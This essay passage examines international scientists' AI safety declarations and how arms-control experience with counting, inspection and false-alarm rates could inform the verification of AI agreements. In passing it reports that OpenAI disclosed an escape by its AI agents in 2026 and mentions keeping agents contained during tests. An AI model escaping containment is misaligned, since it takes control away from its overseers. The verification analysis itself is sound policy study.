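In Venice, however, much of the outside experience came only in the second half of the event. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* reports that the scientists developed their statement in the first half and then presented it to policy experts, including former heads of state, who joined for the second. These experts could react to the text but had less chance to shape it.

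IDAIS held its planned fifth meeting at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists the Safe AI Forum and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative as the hosts. The table doesn't cover the declaration's signatories.

### What a specialist would add

The London declaration is more practical than its predecessors. *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR), gives the text in Chinese and English. The scientists warn that people with very few resources will gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year, and that biological misuse will follow. They want governments to protect critical infrastructure, screen orders for synthetic DNA and give trusted defenders early access to powerful models.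 But several sentences omit details that someone with verification experience would probably have asked about.

Under one proposal, governments and developers would set "frontier cyber capability thresholds that trigger pre-deployment testing and delayed release". A specialist would want to know exactly what has to stay below the threshold, since the same model scores differently with and without software tools, and a developer may release dozens of versions of it. Arms control negotiators have had to settle similar questions. The New START treaty of 2010 counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, although a bomber could carry many more. Bombers normally stood at their bases without nuclear weapons on board, so inspectors had little else to count. Governments might likewise treat a base model and everything fine-tuned from it as one object and test it with a fixed set of tools. The result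 would be inaccurate for some versions, but both sides would use the same rule.

Someone also has to decide how often a test may miss a breach. The London scientists want states to check models for "meaningful uplift for biological misuse for both experts and non-experts". Suppose 10 per cent of novices can complete a laboratory task with only the internet, and governments agree that a model crosses the line if it raises this to 20 per cent. If their test wrongly fails a model with no effect 5 per cent of the time, a trial with 50 people in each group would miss a model that doubles the success rate about 60 per cent of the time. With 200 in each group, the trial would miss such a model about 12 per cent of the time.

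AI researchers can do this calculation as well as anyone, but inspectors have experience choosing a figure that governments will accept and pay for. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for instance, plans its inspections around 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb, and aims to detect the loss of that much unused plutonium within about a month. The London text gives no such figures, so an official couldn't estimate how many testers to hire.

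The same declaration would have "relevant authorities receiving early access to evaluate systems" that could help people make biological weapons. Such access is difficult to arrange even when the authority belongs to the developer's own country. If it belongs to a rival, someone has to decide in advance what the examiners may see. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a site's operators may cover sensitive displays, log off computers and limit inspectors to rooms they pick at random. New START let the host cover a missile's warheads so that inspectors could count them without learning their design. An AI agreement would need equally practical rules about what a tester may ask, record and take home.

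IDAIS has its own expert on this subject, Andrew Yao. In 1982 he described how two millionaires could find out which of them was richer without revealing their wealth to each other. His solution helped to found secure computation, a branch of cryptography that lets people obtain a joint answer while keeping their data private. Secure computation is still far too slow to check a large training run in full, but few people are better placed than Yao to say which smaller checks it could support. He signed all four statements in the table, but little of this expertise is visible in their texts.

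The last skill is drafting wording that remains useful when the parties disagree. The Venice statement, reprinted in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, suggests "conditioning access to markets on compliance with global standards". It doesn't specify who would find a country in breach, who would hear an appeal, or whether trade would continue during the appeal, and a country that lost market access would contest all three.

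A dispute over the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences shows how much wording can matter. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards. In 1983 American satellites found that the Soviet Union was building a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia. The Soviet government said it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted anywhere. Satellite photographs could show where the radar was, but the exception based on purpose let the Soviet side dispute the violation until 1989, when its foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar broke the treaty. Negotiators who remember this will be wary of any AI rule that depends on a system's purpose.

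### What former negotiators expect

People who have negotiated with China also know which subjects tend to fail, and Kimmel's poll roughly measures how their views differ from those of participants in the AI dialogues. The poll covered seven former US officials who had taken part in talks under Obama, Trump or Biden, and six Track II participants. Both groups rated each topic from 1 to 5 for feasibility and for value. Feasibility meant the chance that official talks would lead to meaningful progress, given all the ways such talks go wrong, and value meant how much the topic mattered for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

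The former officials gave only two of the twelve topics a better than even chance, while the Track II group was more hopeful and also considered the topics more urgent. When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, four subjects led:

- AI that could help people make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons;
- biosecurity controls on models;
- risks from non-state actors;
- renewed talks on nuclear risk.

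None of these is about monitoring training runs or inspecting chips. Kimmel thinks the first three did well because technical experts can discuss them and the two governments' interests mostly align. He is much less hopeful about Plan A, a proposal that would involve declarations of computing power and a pause in training by 2029. He thinks China is reluctant to offer the openness and restraint that arms control needs, and is trying to reach nuclear parity before it negotiates.

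The poll was so small that changing one of the seven officials' ratings from 2 to 4 would have raised the group's average by almost 0.3, which could easily move a topic past the middle of the scale. The negotiators included no Chinese officials, who would have to agree to any result. Kimmel also chose people for their experience with China talks or AI dialogues rather than inspections, so the poll is better evidence about diplomacy than about whether a verification method would work.

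The negotiators may also be too pessimistic, since many of the talks they remember collapsed over Taiwan or spying, which had little to do with the subject under discussion. Their judgment is still a useful warning about which subjects to raise first. The London declaration, written five months before Kimmel's article, had already moved towards weapons and non-state actors. Whether or not the scientists had taken advice from diplomats, they chose subjects that Kimmel's respondents rated highly.

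### Does IDAIS need its own inspectors?

Defenders of the statements can say that scientists should set a direction and leave the details to specialists. The London declaration describes its measures against cyberattacks as "illustrative steps", and the Venice statement asked for research on verification because the methods weren't ready. This defence is fair for a first declaration but becomes weaker with each new one, because officials receive the text within days of its signature and need to know what they would be agreeing to.

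The general wording of the red lines may also make agreement look easier than it is. Silicon UK quotes Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who attended the Beijing meeting, as finding "remarkable agreement" on them. He may well be right about the participants, but they did not have to defend the word "substantially" against a legal challenge or send inspectors to check compliance with it.

A second defence is that some signatories do work on verification, and Robert Trager is the best example. He signed in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai and co-wrote the Oxford report on verification by Harack and colleagues. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) cites an earlier paper by Trager and colleagues on certifying jurisdictions. Under that plan, an international body would judge whether a country regulates its AI companies properly, and other countries would restrict trade with those that failed.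 The Beijing statement's call for international audits of national rules, tied to market access, closely resembles this plan. The resemblance is a plausible sign that one specialist among computer scientists can affect a text.

Other dialogues already include people with military or arms control experience. Jack Shanahan, a retired general, has taken part in talks on military AI, according to KPBS. In February 2026, a Track II dialogue on biosecurity produced the *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation* (2026) by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA). They discussed how to stop non-state actors from misusing biology, a topic close to what the London scientists discussed two months later.

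The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue shows how security specialists can narrow a proposal. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes recommendations that two participants published in September 2026. Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only humans should have authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University proposed a similar red line and a military hotline, as well as a shared definition of "meaningful human control" to keep the two countries from using the same words to justify different amounts of autonomy.

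The Beijing red line on cyberattacks depends on the losses an attack might cause. Sisson's rule depends on who starts the attack and what it targets, and investigators could establish the target without first agreeing on the size of the losses. Specialists made the rule clearer but not verifiable, because investigators would still need the attacker's own records to learn whether a human gave the order.

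The most serious objection to recruiting arms controllers is that their experience may not suit software. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) argues that the new US-China channels are not arms control, because they have no verification or enforcement and would not restrain either country. It compares them to confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and lower the risk of accidental escalation. The article argues that Cold War experience can help with such measures, but that AI technology and US-China relations both raise new problems. Because counting worked for missiles, a former missile inspector might look for something to count in AI and choose the wrong thing.

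Including people with extensive knowledge also carries a risk. Guest and Williams warn that participants may reveal a country's AI capabilities, deliberately to build trust or accidentally while discussing something else. They consider red lines, safety practices and possible new institutions relatively safe subjects. An engineer who knows how to defeat a chip's security would be extremely useful in a discussion of chip monitoring, but could also reveal more. This may partly explain why organisers prefer general subjects and prominent professors.

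These objections are a better reason to choose specialists carefully than to leave them out. Specific nuclear inspection methods may be useless for AI, but the habit of asking what to count, how many errors to tolerate and who settles disputes would transfer well. IDAIS would need only two or three such specialists, provided they took part before the others finished the text.

### The National Academies' committee

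The US National Academy of Sciences set up the Committee on International Security and Arms Control in 1980. The committee began regular meetings with a group from the Soviet Academy of Sciences in 1981. A similar dialogue with Chinese scientists began in 1988.

The American members included people who had built weapons, tried to limit them, or done both. Richard Garwin had helped design the first hydrogen bomb and later advised the US government on arms control. Wolfgang Panofsky, who chaired the committee for several years, had led the American scientists at 1959 talks in Geneva on detecting nuclear explosions in space. The Soviet participants included the physicists Yevgeny Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev, both of whom advised Gorbachev. The Chinese participants included Hu Side, a former head of the country's nuclear weapons laboratory.

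These people knew which features of a weapon an inspector could measure and which ones a government would never show. They also met repeatedly, in private, without having to produce a statement at the end of each meeting. A participant could raise an idea, ask colleagues at home about it and return with an objection. IDAIS also has continuity, since Yao, Bengio, Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang have taken part from the start, but each of its meetings has ended with a public statement.

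The Academies' format has its own drawbacks. Scientists who have spent their careers in weapons laboratories may share their governments' assumptions, and outsiders can learn little about what private meetings achieve. The most visible result of the Chinese dialogue is an English-Chinese glossary of about a thousand nuclear security terms, published in 2008, twenty years after the talks began. Despite this shared vocabulary, Thomas reported in *CICIR's Liu Chong on US-China Nuclear Talks* that the sides still disagreed about strategic stability when unofficial nuclear talks between the United States and China resumed in person after the pandemic. In the Chinese account, American participants tied stability to preserving the present balance of power, while the Chinese wanted the United States to accept that China could retaliate.

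The zero in the table also makes IDAIS look weaker by comparison than it is. The AI equivalent of a weapons designer is someone who builds leading models, and IDAIS has had several, including Sam Bowman of Anthropic, Tang Jie of Zhipu AI and Zhu Yibo of StepFun. It has lacked people like Panofsky, who knew the technology and had also tried to agree on an instrument with the other side's experts. Hardly anyone has done that for AI yet, so for now a dialogue would have to combine the two kinds of experience by inviting a chip engineer and a former inspector to work on the same text.

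## Comparing the cases: does proposing verification early help or harm?

The table puts the seven cases side by side under the same four questions.

| Case | Could officials have raised it? | Who must do what, and what is a breach? | Was there a working check at the time? | What governments did, and the evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test monitoring, 1962 and 1986 | Partly, but not with joint signatures or a private American partner | Equipment and sites clear; number of inspections open | Doubtful in 1962; running stations in 1986 | Negotiated over the first plan and approved the second; strong evidence for both, weak for the 1990 protocols |
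| Cyberspace norms | Yes, Dutch officials did | Duty clear; "substantially" undefined | No | Copied the wording into a declaration, an EU law and UN reports; good evidence for the wording |
| Human control of nuclear weapons | Yes, American officials did | Leaders responsible; "control" undefined | No | Two presidents affirmed it; mostly participants' testimony |
| Registering training runs | At home, yes; between rivals, hardly | Duty clear; no threshold or deadline | Partly, from companies' own records | Passed domestic rules but declared nothing to rivals; little evidence |
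| Red lines | Awkward for abilities their own companies want | Behaviour named; no numerical limits | Some tests, none between rivals | Used the phrase but adopted no line; plausible but thin |
| Chip and data centre checks | Yes, but the American version served export controls | No | For counting chips, not for showing what they computed | Put none in an AI agreement; influence on researchers only |
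| Emergency agreements | A hotline, yes; a definition of "incident", less easily | Authorities' jobs clear; no deadline | For sending warnings, not for noticing silence | Announced a US-China channel; weak |

What a proposal required of governments seems to explain more of the last column than anything else. Governments accepted the cyber wording, the Lima sentence and the incident channel, none of which obliged them to admit an inspector or list their data centres. They mostly avoided proposals that would have shown a rival something secret. The 1986 stations are the exception, but they helped Gorbachev show that he had stopped testing.

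Making a proposal precise didn't help much. The London scientists of 1962 described their equipment in detail, but no treaty followed, while Biden and Xi agreed on a sentence that leaves "control" undefined. Governments didn't need a tested method to make commitments that required little of them. Testing mattered more when they accepted intrusive verification, as in the 1990 protocols, which followed the Joint Verification Experiment.

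Most of the successful proposals also had a government promoting them. The Dutch promoted the public core, for example, and the Americans promoted human control. But the black-box proposal failed even though Khrushchev supported it. Mutual chip checks don't seem to have a sponsor in either Washington or Beijing.

Timing is harder to judge, partly because a proposal can fail in one decade and reappear in another. The network that now monitors for nuclear tests includes unattended stations that digitally sign their data, which is close to what the London scientists wanted. Seven cases are too few to show whether they proposed it too early, but other episodes in arms control provide evidence on both sides.

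### Having an answer ready

In 1984, the American political scientist John Kingdon made the standard argument for working on solutions early. As Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain in *Multiple streams analysis*, he argued that three "streams" develop separately as attention moves quickly from one problem to another, experts work slowly on solutions, and politicians gain or lose the will to act. He rejected the idea that governments find a problem, ask officials for solutions and choose the best one. Policy can change a great deal when the three streams come together, but such a "window of opportunity" is brief and most windows close unused.

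Experts who start work when the window opens will therefore probably be too late. They need to have circulated an idea for years beforehand among researchers, officials and interest groups. Kingdon called this "softening". People alter the idea, often by cutting it down, until it looks technically feasible, affordable and acceptable to politicians. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) likewise describes the strongest proposals as technically viable and easy to implement. Kingdon also thought that policymakers may give a problem lasting attention only once they know a solution exists, so a working way to verify an agreement could help create demand for one.

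The Group of Scientific Experts fits this account well. In July 1973 seismologists met at the disarmament conference in Geneva, as they had occasionally since 1958. Two young Swedish defence researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, concluded that occasional meetings would never produce anything concrete. They wanted a standing group with a mandate from governments, according to *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), a history by an Italian seismologist who took part. The Swedish delegation formally proposed one (Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, 1976), and the conference created it on 22 July 1976.

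The Ad Hoc Group of Scientific Experts had to design a network of seismic stations, links to carry the data and centres to analyse it. It didn't have to negotiate a ban or decide whether one was wise. It decided that each station would routinely send a few measurements of every signal, such as its arrival time and size, and would send the full recording only on request. This suited the telex lines of the 1970s, which carried 80 bits a second. The group's third report, in March 1984, included a preliminary operations manual for the data centres, ten years before anyone began negotiating the treaty that would need them.

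The members also tested their design worldwide. In 1984 they exchanged the short measurements, and in 1991 they added full recordings and used experimental centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia. A third test began in 1995 with a prototype of the single international centre that a treaty would need. Most of the data came from natural earthquakes, so governments could learn whether the system worked without revealing anything about their weapons.

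Political support for a complete test ban followed in December 1993, when the UN General Assembly unanimously backed negotiations, according to the Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1996). Talks began the next month. Under their mandate, which the Acronym Institute reproduces, negotiators had to take the group's work into account. Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna write in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, a history of Norway's seismic research institute, that the negotiators "drew heavily" on it. Ringdal was the group's scientific secretary throughout its existence, so he has an interest in this view, but the mandate supports it. The General Assembly adopted the treaty in September 1996 by 158 votes to 3.

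The story gives less support to unofficial dialogues than it first appears to, because governments created the group and sent the experts, so it wasn't Track II. The nearest unofficial equivalent was a study published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute in 1969, in which seismologists from ten countries, including four nuclear powers, outlined a network of 50 to 100 stations. But Dahlman and Israelsson's government turned the general idea into twenty years of paid work.

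By the late 1960s seismologists could already monitor tests about as well as the United States had wanted in 1963, but the treaty still took more than 25 years, so the lack of a monitoring method was not the main obstacle for most of that time. Meanwhile, a government that did not want a ban could send experts to Geneva every year without getting any closer to one.

Even a nearly complete monitoring system has not resolved the political disagreements over the treaty. By late 2021, the treaty's organisation had certified 303 of 337 planned monitoring facilities, and the network had detected all six North Korean nuclear tests. But the treaty can't take effect until 44 named states ratify it, and some still haven't. When the US Senate rejected it in 1999, opponents argued, among other things, that other countries could hide small tests.

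### Ideas from one side

An idea can also mature in one country before a rival country accepts it. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, studied the American scientists, economists and strategists who developed the theory of nuclear arms control. He calls them an "epistemic community", a network of experts recognised as having knowledge that policymakers need. They concluded, among other things, that missile defences could make both the United States and the Soviet Union less safe, since each would build more missiles to overcome the other's defences.

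Adler traces how the American government adopted this thinking as its basis for negotiation and how the ideas spread to the Soviet Union. These ideas ended up in the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. The Soviet side took some persuading, as Premier Alexei Kosygin rejected limits when Defense Secretary Robert McNamara argued for them in 1967. Kosygin's government signed the treaty five years later.

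This is good evidence that experts can shape a position long before negotiations start. But Adler emphasises that the community was national, unlike the international groups of experts described in other studies. Its ideas reached Moscow after Washington had adopted them. If AI follows the same pattern, the American papers on chip monitoring may matter more than the IDAIS statements, provided Washington adopts them and Beijing doesn't reject them for being American.

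The treaty's verification method also came from outside the arms control community. Each side monitored the other mainly with satellites it had built for spying. The theorists who prepared the argument could rely on military budgets to fund the instruments. AI researchers have no equivalent instrument for seeing what a rival's chips have computed.

Kingdon's account has limits as evidence. He studied domestic policy in Washington, where nobody needed a rival government's consent. Cairney and Zahariadis also ask whether researchers can turn his streams and windows from a flexible metaphor into something they can measure. A window is much easier to identify after a policy has passed than to predict.

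### What a premature method can cost

Early technical claims can damage a negotiation if they turn out to be wrong. After the first fully contained underground nuclear test, in September 1957, the US Atomic Energy Commission announced that instruments had not detected it beyond 400 kilometres. Seismologists protested, and the commission raised the figure to 3,700 kilometres because of a recording from Alaska. Console notes that this recording contained many similar signals from the same day, so the second figure was doubtful too. When American negotiators then had to withdraw their confidence in the 180-station network, Soviet negotiators could easily suspect that the Americans were changing the science to avoid a ban.

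The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows what can happen when governments leave out verification. The treaty banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but provided for no inspections. A state that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government joined the convention and secretly expanded its weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

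In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and for years outsiders couldn't prove otherwise. In 1992 Matthew Meselson, the biologist who had explained Soviet secrecy at Harvard in 1962, led a team to the city. They found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

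Developing the checks first is not always best, because waiting for them can delay a ban. Negotiators separated biological weapons from chemical ones partly because they expected an agreement on chemical weapons to need stricter verification. The chemical ban, with its declarations and inspections, was not ready to sign until 1993. In the meantime Iraq built a large chemical arsenal and used it against Iran and its own Kurdish population. If governments had also made the biological ban wait for a reliable way to verify it, they might still not have that ban.

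States later tried to add the checks. Government experts examined 21 possible measures in 1992 and 1993, and in 1995 negotiations began on a protocol that would require states to declare certain facilities and accept visits. Verification was difficult because much of the equipment for making vaccines can also make weapons. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put defence work and companies' secrets at risk. The talks collapsed that year, and states did not create another working group with verification on its agenda until December 2022.

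A critic of early proposals could say that negotiators tried to make an unproven method binding and lost two decades when it failed. A defender could reply that imperfect inspections would have been better than none, and that the new Bush administration was sceptical of arms control treaties in general. Both readings are plausible. Several governments had tested visits at their own sites, but there had been nothing like the seismologists' worldwide tests, so supporters of the protocol had little evidence to answer the American objections.

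Proposing a verification method early can also commit governments to the wrong measure. The 150-kiloton limit of 1974 applied to explosive yield, which outsiders could estimate only by relying on disputed geology. Similarly, compute thresholds become a less reliable guide to a model's capabilities as training becomes more efficient.

AI verification also risks looking like containment. *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*, a Korea Times column by Catherine Thorbecke, cites such a warning from the state-linked account Yuyuan Tantian. The Chinese regulator summoned Nvidia over chip tracking, which suggests that the worry is more than rhetoric.

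### The argument over AI in 2026

Employees of American AI companies have also argued for preparing early. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' escape, 1,134 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta released the letter "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools.

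The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted that the signatories had not called for a pause. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who endorsed the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, also read it as a request to prepare for later coordination. Fortune (2026) called the language "careful and slightly vague". This wording probably helped to attract signatures, and more than 1,200 people soon signed. But "tools" could mean chip monitoring, shared tests or a new international office, so an official who agreed with the whole letter would still have to decide what to fund.

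The prisoner's dilemma in the title of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) is why a slowdown needs verification. Suppose two companies would both prefer a joint slowdown to a race, but each would gain most by racing while the other slows. Neither can safely slow down on trust. If each can detect within two weeks that the other has resumed racing, and can then resume too, cheating gains at most about a two-week lead, which may not be worth ending the agreement for. If detection takes a year, cheating is much more tempting.

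The US government can already slow an American company. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew its newest models for several weeks after the government restricted foreign access to them. But the government can't easily prove to Beijing that American companies have slowed down, or find out whether Chinese ones have.

Some politicians want commitments sooner. In September the New York State Assembly (2026) published a letter from the lawmakers behind three state AI laws, calling on companies to agree on a framework for pacing "immediately". American courts and regulators could help check such a promise among American companies. But a promise between countries made before verification tools existed would leave governments trusting one another to comply, much as they did when they banned biological weapons in 1972.

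Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander (2026) think official talks should aim for much less. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, they propose that technical experts in the two governments regularly discuss how to test for and reduce a short list of risks: cyberattacks, help with weapons, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. The two countries would not trade concessions. MacCarthy and Schonander consider Chris McGuire's goal of modest limits on both countries' AI and Paul Triolo's goal of agreed red lines too ambitious for now.

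Their model is the Lima statement. They think each president affirmed a policy that his country wanted anyway, and that officials negotiated only the timing and context. Sullivan's account of a long negotiation fits that reading less well, and suggests that even parallel statements can take a lot of diplomacy.

A modest exchange avoids most of the dangers of proposing verification too early, because nobody has to defend an unfinished method or accept a fixed number. It also works well for precautions that each country would take regardless of its rival. A company that learns a better way to keep agents inside a test will want to use it even if nobody else does. But parallel action can't replace verification for a pause, because each side's willingness to pause depends on what the other does.

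The two positions are closer than they look, because the letter's signatories wanted research and MacCarthy and Schonander object mainly to bargaining. Experts who compare testing methods would also learn things needed later for verification. The main disagreement is about where the work should lead. MacCarthy and Schonander want any wider forum that grows out of the talks to remain "rigidly non-regulatory", but tools for pacing are of little use without an agreement on pace.

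The letter also has a disadvantage because it came from American employees asking their own government to take the initiative, and Beijing may distrust tools that Washington pays for and designs. The Venice statement had requested money for verification research almost two years earlier, with Chinese signatures and a plan for international teams. Someone who wants to fund such tools would do better to start from the Venice statement.

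Conditions are not good for anything more demanding either. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* expected little from the September summit, partly because Trump rejected calls to slow development, but said talks could lay a foundation for later. Thorbecke cites Concordia AI's finding that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety test results with any release over the past year. Some companies would have to start publishing results before there was much to compare.

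The events of that summer offer a small test of Kingdon's account. The attack on Hugging Face suddenly drew attention to AI agents, and two months later Washington and Beijing announced a channel for incidents, an idea governments had used for decades. They did not choose mutual chip checks, which nobody had ready. Kingdon would predict this, but the channel was also the least demanding option, so we can't tell from this episode whether they chose it because it was ready or because it demanded so little.

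### Research, pilots, declarations and duties

Much of the disagreement about timing goes away once it is clear whether scientists are proposing a verification method for a treaty or for research, because a method far too weak for a treaty may still be worth studying.

| Proposal | AI example | What has to work first | What happens if the method fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Chinese and Western engineers try to break a published design for locating chips | Almost nothing | They publish the flaw and try again |
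| Pilot | Both countries test the design on a few hundred ordinary chips at a neutral site | A prototype that exposes no secrets | They learn how often it is wrong |
| Voluntary declaration | Each government reports the number and rough size of its large training runs | Common definitions and units; ideally a rough outside check | Each doubts the other's honesty |
| Binding duty | Each government keeps training below a limit and accepts checks | Known error rates, resistance to a determined cheat, and a way to resolve disputes | Governments make false accusations or miss real violations |

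A binding duty needs a much better method because every error can become an accusation. Suppose two countries have 500 declared data centres between them and check each one monthly. If the check wrongly reports a violation 1 per cent of the time, the number of false alarms a year is

500 × 12 × 0.01 = 60

If one data centre breaks the rules and the check catches it once, only one alarm in 61 is genuine. In a pilot, engineers would be glad to learn this and would improve the check. Under a treaty, officials would have to investigate every alarm, about 20 times the three inspections a year that Khrushchev was willing to accept. The experts of 1958 similarly expected their network to leave some tremors unexplained and in need of inspection, about 20 a year by the Soviet estimate and 100 by the American one.

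Adding a second, independent check, and raising an alarm only when both report a violation, would cut false alarms from 60 a year to fewer than one. But if each check detects 90 per cent of real violations, both will detect only 81 per cent of them. The errors may not be independent either, because the same fault in a chip could cause both checks to fail. Governments can choose a sensible balance between false alarms and missed violations only if somebody has measured these rates, which is the main purpose of a pilot.

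The test ban treaty is also a possible model for handling uncertain alarms. Its international secretariat collects and analyses the data, but the member states decide whether someone has broken the rules. An AI body could likewise report measurements and leave that decision to governments. It would then not have to accuse a powerful country over a 1 per cent anomaly, although each government would need its own experts to interpret the results.

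The Group of Scientific Experts took twenty years to move from design through tests to a binding text. The Americans and Soviets took four years to get from private stations to the 1990 protocols. The biological weapons negotiators went from a list of possible measures to a draft treaty without a comparable joint test.

For AI, chip counts and location checks seem ready for a joint pilot, and an exchange of testing methods could begin now. Governments could also declare the number of their large training runs once they agree on how to count them, since the remaining obstacles are mostly political. Partial re-running and records of what a chip has computed still need research. No method is yet good enough to support a binding limit against a government determined to cheat, especially one with a hidden data centre. By this measure, the Beijing demand that developers prove their systems safe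 came too early, but the Venice scientists' verification proposals did not, because they mostly called for research.
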